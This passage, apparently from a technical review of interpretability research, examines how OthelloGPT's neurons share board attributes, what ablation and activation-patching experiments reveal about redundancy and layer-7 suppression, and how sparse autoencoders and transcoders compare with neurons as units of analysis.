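Du and colleagues took a first step towards answering this for the state of a square. They trained their own 8-layer OthelloGPT and a probe for "mine" on each layer. For every square, they counted the neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction. They mainly present the results for input weights, but found similar results for output weights.

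The threshold of 0.2 is well above chance. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, so the threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. If a layer's 2,048 neurons were random, comparing them with 64 squares would give fewer than one match on average. Trained weights aren't random, and directions for different squares can overlap, so some accidental matches are still likely. But if many neurons match a square, many of them probably read its state.

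Those neurons may still do different things. Since 0.2² is 0.04, a neuron can pass the threshold when "this square is mine" accounts for only 4% of its input weights. A neuron that gave equal weight to 25 squares, with directions at right angles to each other, would be exactly at the threshold for all of them.

Neurons that read the same attribute can detect different board patterns. For example, the diagonal pattern C0, D1, E2 requires its last square, E2, to be mine. E2 is also the far end of 15 other patterns that can make a move legal, including one along its row that starts at E7. If the model had exactly one neuron for each pattern, 16 neurons would read "E2 is mine". The longest of these patterns has six squares, so with equal weights even its neuron would have a cosine similarity of 1/√6, or 0.41, with "E2 is mine". All 16 neurons would therefore count towards E2, although each detects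 a different pattern.

Du and colleagues published their counts as heatmaps of the board. They describe the matches as dispersed, without the clear structure they saw in sparse autoencoder features, which concentrated on corners and edges in layer 1. Wide dispersion would be expected if many neurons each read a few squares, but it is equally consistent with duplicate neurons and partial detectors.

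### How many neurons follow the same rule

Maar's survey of captures covered whole rules instead of single squares. Each rule specifies a square held by the opponent, a direction, and the number of my discs, from one to six, between that square and the disc just played. A capture rule is thus a board pattern one move later, after a player has filled the empty square.

Maar's uneven counts of neurons per rule may not mean that OthelloGPT has dozens of duplicate neurons for some captures and no neuron for others, because both extremes have simpler explanations.

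A rule without a matching neuron may still have mixed detectors that each average below Maar's threshold. One neuron can also match several rules. L1N1411, for example, fits three rules along one diagonal, with two, three and four discs to flip, and could count towards all of them. Rules that apply mostly late in the game could also match neurons that respond to the move number. For instance, a capture of six discs is hardly possible until the board has filled up, so a neuron that fires late in the game might pass the threshold without responding to the discs on that line.

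The evidence for sharing is better for legal moves, because Lin and colleagues used a much stricter criterion. Their 610 board-pattern neurons average about ten for each of the 60 playable squares, even excluding neurons with less exact descriptions. The model must therefore have several neurons that respond to the legality of at least some moves.

The average doesn't show which patterns each neuron covers. C0 has 16 patterns, so ten neurons could each cover one or two, or all ten could cover the same few. The answer probably differs between layers as well. Most layer-7 pattern neurons lower the logit of the move they detect, so a layer-5 neuron and a layer-7 neuron for the same patterns usually have opposite effects on that logit, even if they fire in the same positions.

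### The same trigger with different outputs

Singh and colleagues compared two rankings of the neurons responsible for an attribute, using "the last move flipped G2" as the example. One used decision trees to find the neurons whose firing best matched the flip. The other used the neurons' weights to find those that write "G2 is theirs" when the flip happens. Because the flip makes G2 the opponent's, one might expect the two rankings to pick out mostly the same neurons.

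Yet only two of the four neurons whose firing best matched the flip write that update. Ranking by F1 score favours neurons that fire only for the flip, whatever they write, while ranking by weights favours those that write the expected update, even if they also fire at other times.

Whether the four neurons share an attribute depends on what "represents" means. All four represent the flip if the criterion is correlation with the game, but at most two could be duplicates if it is their effect on the model. The other two would score well in Chowdhury and colleagues' search for neurons that fire together and write different things. This arrangement makes sense because a flip changes who owns G2 and may also matter for lines through G2, and separate neurons can handle these consequences.

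Four neurons for one attribute are a small sample, but they give reason not to infer redundancy from firing alone. Neurons that share a rule in a list such as Singh and colleagues' searchable index are candidates for redundancy, and testing them still requires comparing their output weights and ablating them together.

### Many neurons can write one board

When Singh and colleagues erased the board directions from the residual stream after layer 5, a retrained probe scored only 33%. This result is compatible with several neurons representing the same attribute, because any number of neurons can write to a single representation in the stream.

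The reason is that the stream is a sum. Let d be the direction for "C4 is theirs". The amount that one layer's neurons add along this direction is:

total = a₁ (w_out,1 · d) + a₂ (w_out,2 · d) + … + a₂₀₄₈ (w_out,2048 · d)

A later neuron that reads along direction d receives only the total, whether it came from one large contribution or twenty small ones. For example, L1N421 and the two neurons that contribute most alongside it supply about two thirds of one update to C4. Erasing d removes everything these neurons wrote along it, so the retrained probe fails regardless of how many neurons contributed.

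The experiment can't rule out every kind of second copy either. Suppose the stream has just two numbers, and both are 1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is theirs. A probe trained in the usual way would give both numbers equal weight and read along the direction (1, 1). Erasing that direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so a new probe would find nothing. Two copies that always agree are geometrically a single signal in a diagonal direction. The drop to 33% is strong evidence against a second linear copy that could differ from the first, such as an older version of the board that some layers had not yet updated, but it is no evidence for or against nonlinear copies.

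Having many neurons write to one board helps when each follows an imperfect rule. L1N421 was right in 84% of the test games in which it fired. If three neurons were each that accurate about a square and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 93% of the time. Real errors are probably less independent, because neurons that read the same squares tend to be wrong in the same positions. Neurons in later layers can also correct the total by writing in the opposite direction.

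Models with spare capacity may also be more likely to use several neurons for the same attribute. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French text in models of different sizes. Removing one of these neurons raised the loss on French text by 8% in their smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. They also suggest that larger models may replace one general neuron with several more specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. OthelloGPT has 16,384 neurons, but its task is far narrower than predicting text, so it may still have spare capacity.

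Duplicate features in a transcoder may come from its own training rather than from the transformer. Zhang, for example, found a feature with 29 duplicates that could have arisen this way.

### Structure in the shared board

So far, the board representation has been a list of separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these 192 directions have a common structure. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state (mine, theirs and empty), and combines them:

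score(square s, state c) = r_s · (B f_c)

Here r_s is the vector for the square and f_c is the vector for the state. The probe applies a linear map to the residual stream to get B, a matrix that represents the whole board position. A high score means square s is in state c. The probe uses the same f_mine for every square, whereas an ordinary linear probe learns "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" independently.

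This probe reaches 99% accuracy on the stream near the end of the model with 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Lee and colleagues checked whether any compression would do as well by compressing the ordinary probe with a standard method that ignores squares and states. At about the same number of parameters, that compressed probe was 85% accurate. Editing the board through the new probe also changed the model's predicted moves as intended, with almost no errors.

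The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, which nobody gave the model. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. Some of this comes from the probe and the statistics of Othello positions, since the figure was still 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same positions. The rest appears to come from OthelloGPT.

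The vectors for nearby squares can overlap, which makes it harder to identify neurons that share an attribute. Suppose the vectors for C4 and B4 are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron writes "mine" for C4 alone. Reading B4 then gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, as if the neuron had also written to B4 at 60% strength. The true overlaps must be small enough for the probe to tell the squares apart, but a cosine threshold as low as 0.2 could still attribute one neuron to several neighbouring squares. Du and colleagues' counts may include some neurons for this reason.

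Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT builds the board from separate vectors for squares and states, and they didn't study how its neurons relate to this structure. With 64 dimensions for the squares, their probe is only a rearrangement of the ordinary one, in which each square can have its own dimension. The squares' vectors have to overlap only in the compressed version, which fits 64 squares into 52 dimensions. A neuron that writes to several adjacent squares could be using a shared structure or simply adding up separate directions.

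## What happens when neurons are removed, singly or in groups?

Nanda found no single neuron that OthelloGPT needed in order to recognise C0 as legal in one position. But in a nearly identical position where C0 was illegal, changing one neuron's activation made the model treat C0 as almost legal. What an experimenter does when "removing" a neuron helps explain how both can be true.

### What replaces the missing activation

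Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another number, since the network still needs a value there to run. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many positions, and resample ablation, a form of activation patching, uses its activation on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model.

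Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on a matched input without the attribute, and v the replacement. The size of the intervention is then:

k = (a − v) / (a − a′)

If k is 0, nothing has changed. If k is 1, the neuron behaves exactly as if the attribute were absent. Here are three invented neurons:

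| Activation with the pattern | Activation without it | Positions with the pattern | k for zero ablation | k for mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 3 | 0.6 |

If a neuron is usually silent and fires for a rare board pattern, zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect. If a neuron is always active, zero ablation removes three times as much as the pattern adds, and the damage may have little to do with the pattern. OthelloGPT contains some neurons that are active at every move. With resample ablation, the amount removed depends on the input that supplies the replacement activation, and it can be 0 if that input contains the same pattern.

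### Sufficient but not necessary

Activation patching can run in two directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a neuron's activation from a run where C0 is legal into one where it is not tests whether the neuron is sufficient to restore the prediction that C0 is legal. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the neuron is necessary to maintain that prediction.

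Removing a neuron and restoring it can give different results, depending on how neurons combine. If two neurons are redundant, removing one doesn't change the prediction, but restoring one in a run where both are inactive recovers it. If the model needs both, removing either one breaks the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

Nanda ran both tests on the two versions of the game, in which C0 is legal after H0 but illegal after G0. G0 lies on a diagonal with F1 and E2, so the move may have captured E2 and broken the pattern that L5N1393 detects. Nanda measured C0's logit, rescaled so that its value was 0 after G0 and 1 after H0.

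Nanda first patched whole layers and found that the MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. Testing all 16,384 neurons would have taken too long, so he tested only those whose activations differed most between the two runs. None of these was necessary, although the layer-7 neurons mattered a little. Patching in the other direction showed that several neurons had a large effect, and restoring L5N1393 alone recovered 75% of the difference in C0's logit.

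Such a mismatch can arise even when no neuron compensates for another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which components add to a score whose sign decides the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its values on two inputs, whereas deleting it changes the score by its value on one input. Khemais constructs cases with no repair mechanism in which patching any one component flips the answer but deleting any one component does not.

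That explanation doesn't fit Nanda's result, however. Nanda used the same two activations in both directions and measured a logit instead of a yes/no decision. If the neurons' effects on C0's logit simply added up, replacing L5N1393's activation after H0 with its activation after G0 would have removed 75% of the difference. Later parts of the model must have responded differently in the two directions.

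### How layer 7 responded to L5N1393

The 75% was much more than L5N1393's direct contribution to the logit. To find the source of the rest, Nanda compared the patched run with the two original runs. In each original run, a single layer-7 neuron strongly lowered C0's logit. These are probably the two neurons whose contributions differed by +2.43 and −2.47 between the runs. If one neuron lowers C0 after G0 and the other lowers it by about as much after H0, layer 7 as a whole appears to make no difference between the runs.

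When Nanda restored L5N1393 in the G0 run, both of these neurons became much weaker. Part of the 75% therefore came from reducing suppression that is present in both original runs. This may be because the first neuron lowers the logits of moves that look illegal, while the second lowers the logits of legal moves when they are already too high. With only L5N1393 restored, C0 may look too legal to activate the first neuron but not legal enough to activate the second. In that case, the 75% would overstate how much L5N1393 contributes in ordinary play.

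L5N1393 also changed some layer-6 neurons, and it may act through the attention heads of layer 7. Maar tested how much the model depends on that route by changing the input to layer 7's MLP for the current move. The MLP received only the sum of the residual stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention. This removed everything layers 1 to 6 had written directly to the stream, but the attention heads could still read it. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top-ranked moves rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Neurons in the middle layers therefore have two routes to the output, one direct and one through layer 7's attention. The model can do almost entirely without the direct route, which is the only one that direct logit attribution measures.

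### Does dropout explain the redundancy?

*Superposition and dropout* notes that dropout encourages some redundancy, because information stored in only one place can vanish at any time during training. Nanda suspected that dropout caused both the lack of necessary neurons and the behaviour of layer 7.

The type of dropout matters, though. OthelloGPT's training applied dropout to attention and to the residual stream. Residual dropout acts after a layer has summed its neurons' outputs, zeroing random entries of the resulting vector before it is added to the stream. Two duplicate neurons in the same layer would lose the same entries, so the second gives no protection. A copy in a different layer would help, because each layer loses a different random set. This dropout is therefore a better reason to expect backups in other layers than duplicates in the same layer.

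Models trained without dropout can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one such language model, with 7 billion parameters. In their examples, when they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate the compensation at about 70% of the removed component's contribution.

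When a neuron is removed, later components may seem to compensate because they stop counteracting its signal, not because a new response switches on. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal even in the undamaged model, and this effect shrank roughly in proportion as the signal weakened. Another 16 reinforced the signal. OthelloGPT's layer-7 neurons could be doing the same as the 52 counteracting components.

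A network without dropout can also depend heavily on very few neurons. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions. Its last MLP has 91 neurons that each fire when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

The experimenters took 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, and replaced the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages. For that cell, the correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66, so the damage was specific to the cell whose neurons were replaced.

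No comparable removal in OthelloGPT has had such a large effect. But the Sudoku model also differs in its task, its size and where these neurons are in the network, so the comparison doesn't show that dropout is responsible. Retraining OthelloGPT without dropout and repeating the same ablations would be a fairer test.

### Why layer 7 suppresses legal moves

Lin and colleagues ablated the board-pattern neurons one at a time, testing each on games that contained at least one of the patterns that neuron detects. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. These figures must be percentage points, because 1.5 points shared among 59 other squares is about 0.03 each. In layer 7, removing a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

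The difference is even larger when measured by training loss. Suppose ten moves are legal, so each should have a probability of 10%. If one falls to 8.5% and the other nine split the rest equally, the model's average loss rises by about 0.0014. If one rises to 25% instead, the loss rises by about 0.072, roughly fifty times as much.

Lin and colleagues' explanation, that layer 7 evens out moves that are legal along several lines, is easy to put into numbers. If each line adds 5 to a move's logit, a move with three lines gets 15 and a move with one gets 5, which makes the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. A layer-7 neuron can fix this by subtracting the excess:

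x − ReLU(x − 5) = min(x, 5)

Here x is the evidence for a move, and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU is almost the same when its input is far from zero. The neuron takes x as input, has a bias of −5, and subtracts its activation from x, so moves with evidence of 15 and 5 both end up at 5.

This arrangement would also make earlier neurons look unimportant. If an experimenter removes the neuron for one of the three lines, the evidence drops from 15 to 10, and the capped logit is still 5. The neuron would matter only when no other line makes the move legal. Lin and colleagues averaged over all positions containing any of a neuron's patterns, which could partly explain the small effect in layers 3 to 6.

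With ten legal moves, a drop from 10% to 8.5% means the move's logit falls by only about 0.18. Even if all of a square's roughly ten pattern neurons had this effect, the total would be less than 2, while the gap between the logits of legal and illegal moves in Nanda's games is about 9. The separate effects therefore fall far short of explaining that gap. Either the neurons overlap or much of the evidence that a move is legal comes from elsewhere.

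### Replacing neurons with their rules

Singh and colleagues tested many neurons together. They selected those whose decision tree had an R² above 0.7 and replaced each one's activation with the tree's prediction. They began with the first few layers and gradually added more, then repeated this starting from the later layers. They left out layer 7, which they found hard to describe with simple rules.

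The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities stayed close to the originals. When Singh and colleagues instead removed the same neurons or replaced them with their averages, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the model could do without any one of the neurons Nanda tested, but not without all the rule-like neurons at once. Because replacing the neurons with their averages also hurt performance, the damage is less likely to have come only from setting activations to unnatural zeros.

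The trees' success suggests that the variation they miss matters little for predicting legal moves, at least while the other neurons are intact. In layer 5, for example, 1,135 neurons kept their true activations and could have corrected some of the trees' errors. Removing 913 neurons from a layer of 2,048 might also do serious damage whichever neurons they are, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally large groups of other neurons to show how much the rule-like neurons differ from the rest.

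### Removing all the neurons for one pattern

Singh and colleagues also ran a narrower test with a control. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They picked patterns at equal distances from the centre of the board and decided at random which one to target. The steps were:

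1. Use the index of rules to find the neurons that respond to the target pattern.
2. In 500 test games, collect the positions that contain the target pattern but not the control pattern, and those that contain the control pattern but not the target.
3. Set the same neurons to zero in both sets of positions, and measure how much the prediction for the square suffers.

For example, they could remove the neurons for the diagonal that makes C0 legal. If those neurons detect only the diagonal, the prediction for C0 should suffer in the first set and stay the same in the second. Singh and colleagues report averages for all the squares, and separately for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

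| Effect of removing the neurons | All 60: target | All 60: control | Outer 48: target | Outer 48: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Positions where it keeps under 10% of its probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Positions where it keeps under 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
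| Positions where it keeps under 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Fall in legal-move accuracy (percentage points) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.065 |

The target effect is larger than the control effect on every measure, but the ratio varies from about 2 to 10. Across all 60 squares, the fall in probability is less than twice as large as in the control. The tenfold difference comes from using the strictest threshold and leaving out the 12 playable squares closest to the centre. Singh and colleagues left these out because they had seen weak results there, which they attribute to behaviour that the squares share. That may be right, but choosing the subset after seeing the results weakens the evidence.

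Accuracy hardly changes because Singh and colleagues count a prediction as accurate whenever all the legal moves have higher logits than the illegal ones. In one example, the logit of D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, but the prediction still counted as accurate because illegal moves were at about 2.19. If D1 had been one of eight legal moves with equal logits, the same fall would have cut its probability from 12.5% to about 0.16%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes/no measures can hide significant effects in this way, and they generally prefer differences between logits.

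The ablation was incomplete even when measured in logits, since a fall of 1.85 is only about a fifth of the gap of 9 between legal and illegal moves. The move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions for the outer squares.

One reason could be that some of the chosen positions contain a third pattern. Every playable square has at least 15 patterns, and the experiment excluded only one. If C0 is legal along its column as well as the diagonal, a model without the diagonal's neurons should still predict C0. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model also predicts these moves in other ways that their method misses.

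In the control, where the diagonal was absent, removing the diagonal's neurons still lowered the move's logit by about 0.7. Some of those neurons probably respond to several lines through the square, or to earlier evidence that the move is legal. Others may have loose rules that the target pattern happens to satisfy. The neurons for one line are therefore only partly separate from those for another.

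### Keeping only the neurons for one rule

Experimenters can also keep a chosen group of neurons and remove everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists this as one of six choices that define an ablation, along with the replacement value, the positions in the sequence and whether the experimenter destroys or restores a signal.

Maar did this for captures. For each move, a program worked out which capture rules applied, kept the neurons in the layer under study that were matched to those rules, and replaced all the others with their averages. Maar then looked at the squares where the layer normally changes the probe's reading of whether the last move flipped the disc, and tested whether the few remaining neurons produced the same changes. The baseline was the same layer with all its neurons replaced by their averages.

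The matched neurons did no better than the baseline, except in later layers. This exception doesn't strongly support the rules, because so many neurons in those layers matched a rule that much of each layer stayed intact. Maar also tried replacing the kept neurons' activations with their averages over positions where the rule applied.

Maar gives two reasons for caution besides the loose criterion for matching neurons to rules. The experiment covered only one kind of rule, and the code may have had a bug, since Maar had checked only one example thoroughly. In that example, neuron L1N1411 did produce the expected flip. Maar's lesson was to test a few randomly chosen rules before running the full experiment.

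Maar's test is also much harder to pass than Singh and colleagues' replacement, which kept every neuron that had no good tree. Maar sometimes kept only a handful of neurons in a layer. If a flip depends on the sum of many neurons that each respond to several things, keeping only the few with the clearest averages would fail even without a bug.

### Which neurons to remove together

The group ablations are the best evidence that OthelloGPT has partial detectors, meaning different neurons that cover different lines through the same square. The evidence for duplicates and backups is weaker. Lin and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and Singh and colleagues removed whole groups, but they used different positions and measures, so comparing their results doesn't show whether removing two neurons together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone.

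To find out, an experimenter could take positions where only one line makes C0 legal and remove that line's neurons singly, in pairs and all together. The experiment would also have to account for suppression by layer 7, which can make ordinary neurons look like backups. Suppose neurons A and B each add 5 to C0's logit, and layer 7 trims anything above 5. Or suppose A adds 5 and a backup B, in layer 6, adds 5 only when A is missing. The table gives the fall in C0's logit and the interaction I, which is the effect of removing both neurons minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. "Frozen" means that the layer-7 neurons keep the activations they had before the ablation.

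| Arrangement | Layer 7 | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active neurons and trimming | free | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two active neurons and trimming | frozen | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| One active neuron and a backup | free | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One active neuron and a backup | frozen | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With layer 7 free to respond, the two arrangements give identical results. Freezing it tells them apart.

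A larger ablation could remove the neurons for every line through C0 at once. If C0's logit then fell to the level of illegal moves, neurons with simple rules would, as a group, be necessary for predicting C0. If it stayed well above that level, the remaining evidence for C0 would have to come from neurons without such rules or from attention. Mixed detectors, which identify an attribute only through their combined activity, are one possible source, but none of these experiments tested for them directly.

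The last-move neurons in layer 0 are a simpler case, and they may only duplicate the moves' embeddings. The evidence in *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* comes from what these neurons write, not from removing them. If the model can use the embedding instead, removing L0N1442 should have little effect on the model's predictions after B3 is played.

In the run where C0 is legal, one could set L5N1393 to its activation after G0. One could then do the same to other neurons one by one, each time choosing the one that lowers C0's logit most, until the model no longer predicts C0. The number of neurons changed would be an upper limit on the minimum needed to remove that prediction.

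## Are learned sparse features a better unit of analysis than neurons?

Studying neurons one at a time can miss mixed detectors. If OthelloGPT relies on many of them, a better unit of analysis might be a direction in the space of a layer's 2,048 activations, since a direction can involve many neurons. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to search for such directions without specifying in advance what they should represent.

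### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three attributes: that A0, A7 or H0 is a legal move. If at most one of these moves is legal at a time, the layer could use this code:

| Legal corner | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A0 | 1 | 0 |
| A7 | 0 | 1 |
| H0 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 fires for A0 and H0, and neuron 2 for A7 and H0. But each attribute has its own direction in the plane of the two activations: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Later neurons can recover all three from the activations a₁ and a₂:

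A0 is legal: ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

A7 is legal: ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

H0 is legal: ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

This is superposition, with three features in two dimensions, and it causes interference. If A0 and A7 are both legal, the activations are (1, 1), and the later neurons compute all three attributes incorrectly. The code works only if the attributes rarely hold at the same time, so theories of superposition usually assume that features are sparse.

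*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons each have a default activation of 2. One attribute raises both activations by 1, and another raises neuron 1's by 1 and lowers neuron 2's by 1. Both neurons respond to both attributes, but the attributes' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles and don't interfere. So a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

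OthelloGPT has little need for superposition to represent the board alone, since its residual stream has 512 dimensions for the 252 attributes of squares and legal moves. The 960 board patterns would be harder to fit because they outnumber the dimensions. The square attributes are also far from sparse. Each square is mine, theirs or empty, so a third of the 192 square attributes are true in any given position.

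### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as the residual stream after some layer, and rebuilds it from a long list of features:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f holds the feature activations, often several thousand of them. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with a length of 1, and b_e and b_d are constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of:

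‖x − x̂‖ + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The training uses no information about the board.

The penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the model represents "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" by adding 1 along two directions at right angles. When both are true, the penalty for using two separate features is 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). The penalty for using a single feature for "C4 and D4 are both mine", which points halfway between the two directions, is only √2, or about 1.41 (times λ). If neighbouring squares often have the same owner, the autoencoder may learn features for combinations of squares even though the model represents each square separately.

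A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. Like a neuron, each of its features has input weights, a threshold and output weights. However, a transcoder usually has many more features than the MLP has neurons, with only a few active at a time.

### Features found in Othello models

An early test in 2024 was discouraging for sparse features. Linear probes on a newly trained OthelloGPT could classify 180 of the 192 square attributes well, all except those of the four centre squares. In an autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 6, single features classified only nine of those 180 well. All nine attributes were whether a particular square was empty, which the model can compute without tracking flipped discs.

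"Good" here meant an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a random position with the attribute has a higher activation than a random position without it. Using an earlier layer and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33, and a follow-up that enforced sparsity in other ways reached 45. The model was weak, with an error rate of 5%, but another team got very similar results on Li and colleagues' original model, so the model's weakness is unlikely to be the main reason.

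*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* is more positive. It describes separate dictionaries for the output of every attention layer and every MLP in a six-layer model with a width of 128. Many features in the first layer respond to the last move, and many in the middle layers respond to a disc on a particular square. In the last layer, attention features mark empty squares, while MLP features mark legal moves and directly raise their logits.

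The paper concludes that dictionaries recover every type of feature that researchers had found with probes. This is compatible with the discouraging result, because a dictionary can contain every type and still lack features for most squares. Du and colleagues also prefer autoencoder features to probe directions, because they think probe directions mainly reflect what is useful for classification. They report autoencoder features for the stability of squares.

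### Coverage and board reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated autoencoders with two scores instead of examples. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model with the same architecture, both on the residual stream after the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from zero).

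Coverage measures how well single features match single attributes. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For each attribute g in a set G, the score uses the feature with the highest F1 score and averages the results:

coverage = (1 / |G|) · sum over g of max over i of F1(feature i is on; g)

Board reconstruction measures what the features reveal together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every attribute that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 new games, they predict that an attribute holds whenever at least one feature with its label is on, and compute the F1 score for the whole board. The best results were:

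| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two scores differ because many features detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose five features each detect a different fifth of the positions where C4 is mine, with perfect precision. Together they reconstruct the attribute perfectly, but the best single feature has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33. Each feature is a partial detector, as neurons can be, so switching from neurons to sparse features doesn't guarantee one unit for each attribute.

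The Othello coverage score is also lower than it should be. Cao and colleagues reran the evaluation code and found that it leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 attributes. Only 128 can contribute, so the highest possible score is 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, as their results suggest, the average F1 score for the 128 attributes is about 0.78, and the untrained model's 0.27 becomes about 0.4. That is only slightly better than a feature that is always on. A given square is "mine" in roughly 23% of positions, so such a feature would score 2 × 0.23 / 1.23, or about 0.37.

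The chess model also has features for attributes beyond single squares, including one that fires when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. The untrained model is an essential comparison for these attributes:

| Attribute of the chess position | Probe, trained model | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
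| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The feature for having a queen scores very well, but an untrained model does nearly as well, probably because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on. The perfect score for check may not require the model to represent the board either, since chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. The result for en passant is more convincing because the trained model scores far higher than the untrained one.

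Karvonen and colleagues did not score MLP neurons, so their results don't show that sparse features are better than neurons. Both scores would work for neurons unchanged. But coverage takes the best of all the available units, which gives an autoencoder with 8,192 features an advantage over a layer of 2,048 neurons. The comparison would also be unfair to one layer's neurons because the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so later neurons don't have to compute information such as which squares are empty. A dictionary trained on the same MLP would be a fairer comparison.

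Using an untrained model as a control doesn't rule out every false success. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. To check for this problem in Othello, researchers would need to run such an autoencoder on the trained model.

The design of the autoencoder also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds on the same layer of OthelloGPT. Each had 8,192 features, with an average of 184 to 260 active at a time. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A researcher who used only the worst one might conclude that the model's board representation was mostly uninterpretable.

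### Rules for transcoder features

Zhang's six-layer model of six-by-six Othello has a width of 128, with 512 neurons in each MLP. When a position has k legal moves, on average 99.62% of the model's k top-ranked moves are legal. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder with 8,192 features, 16 times the number of neurons in that layer's MLP.

A feature in this transcoder is off unless its weighted input z exceeds its own threshold θ, and otherwise its activation is z. Zhang trained each transcoder inside the frozen transformer to minimise:

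error in predicting the next move + λ · (number of active features)

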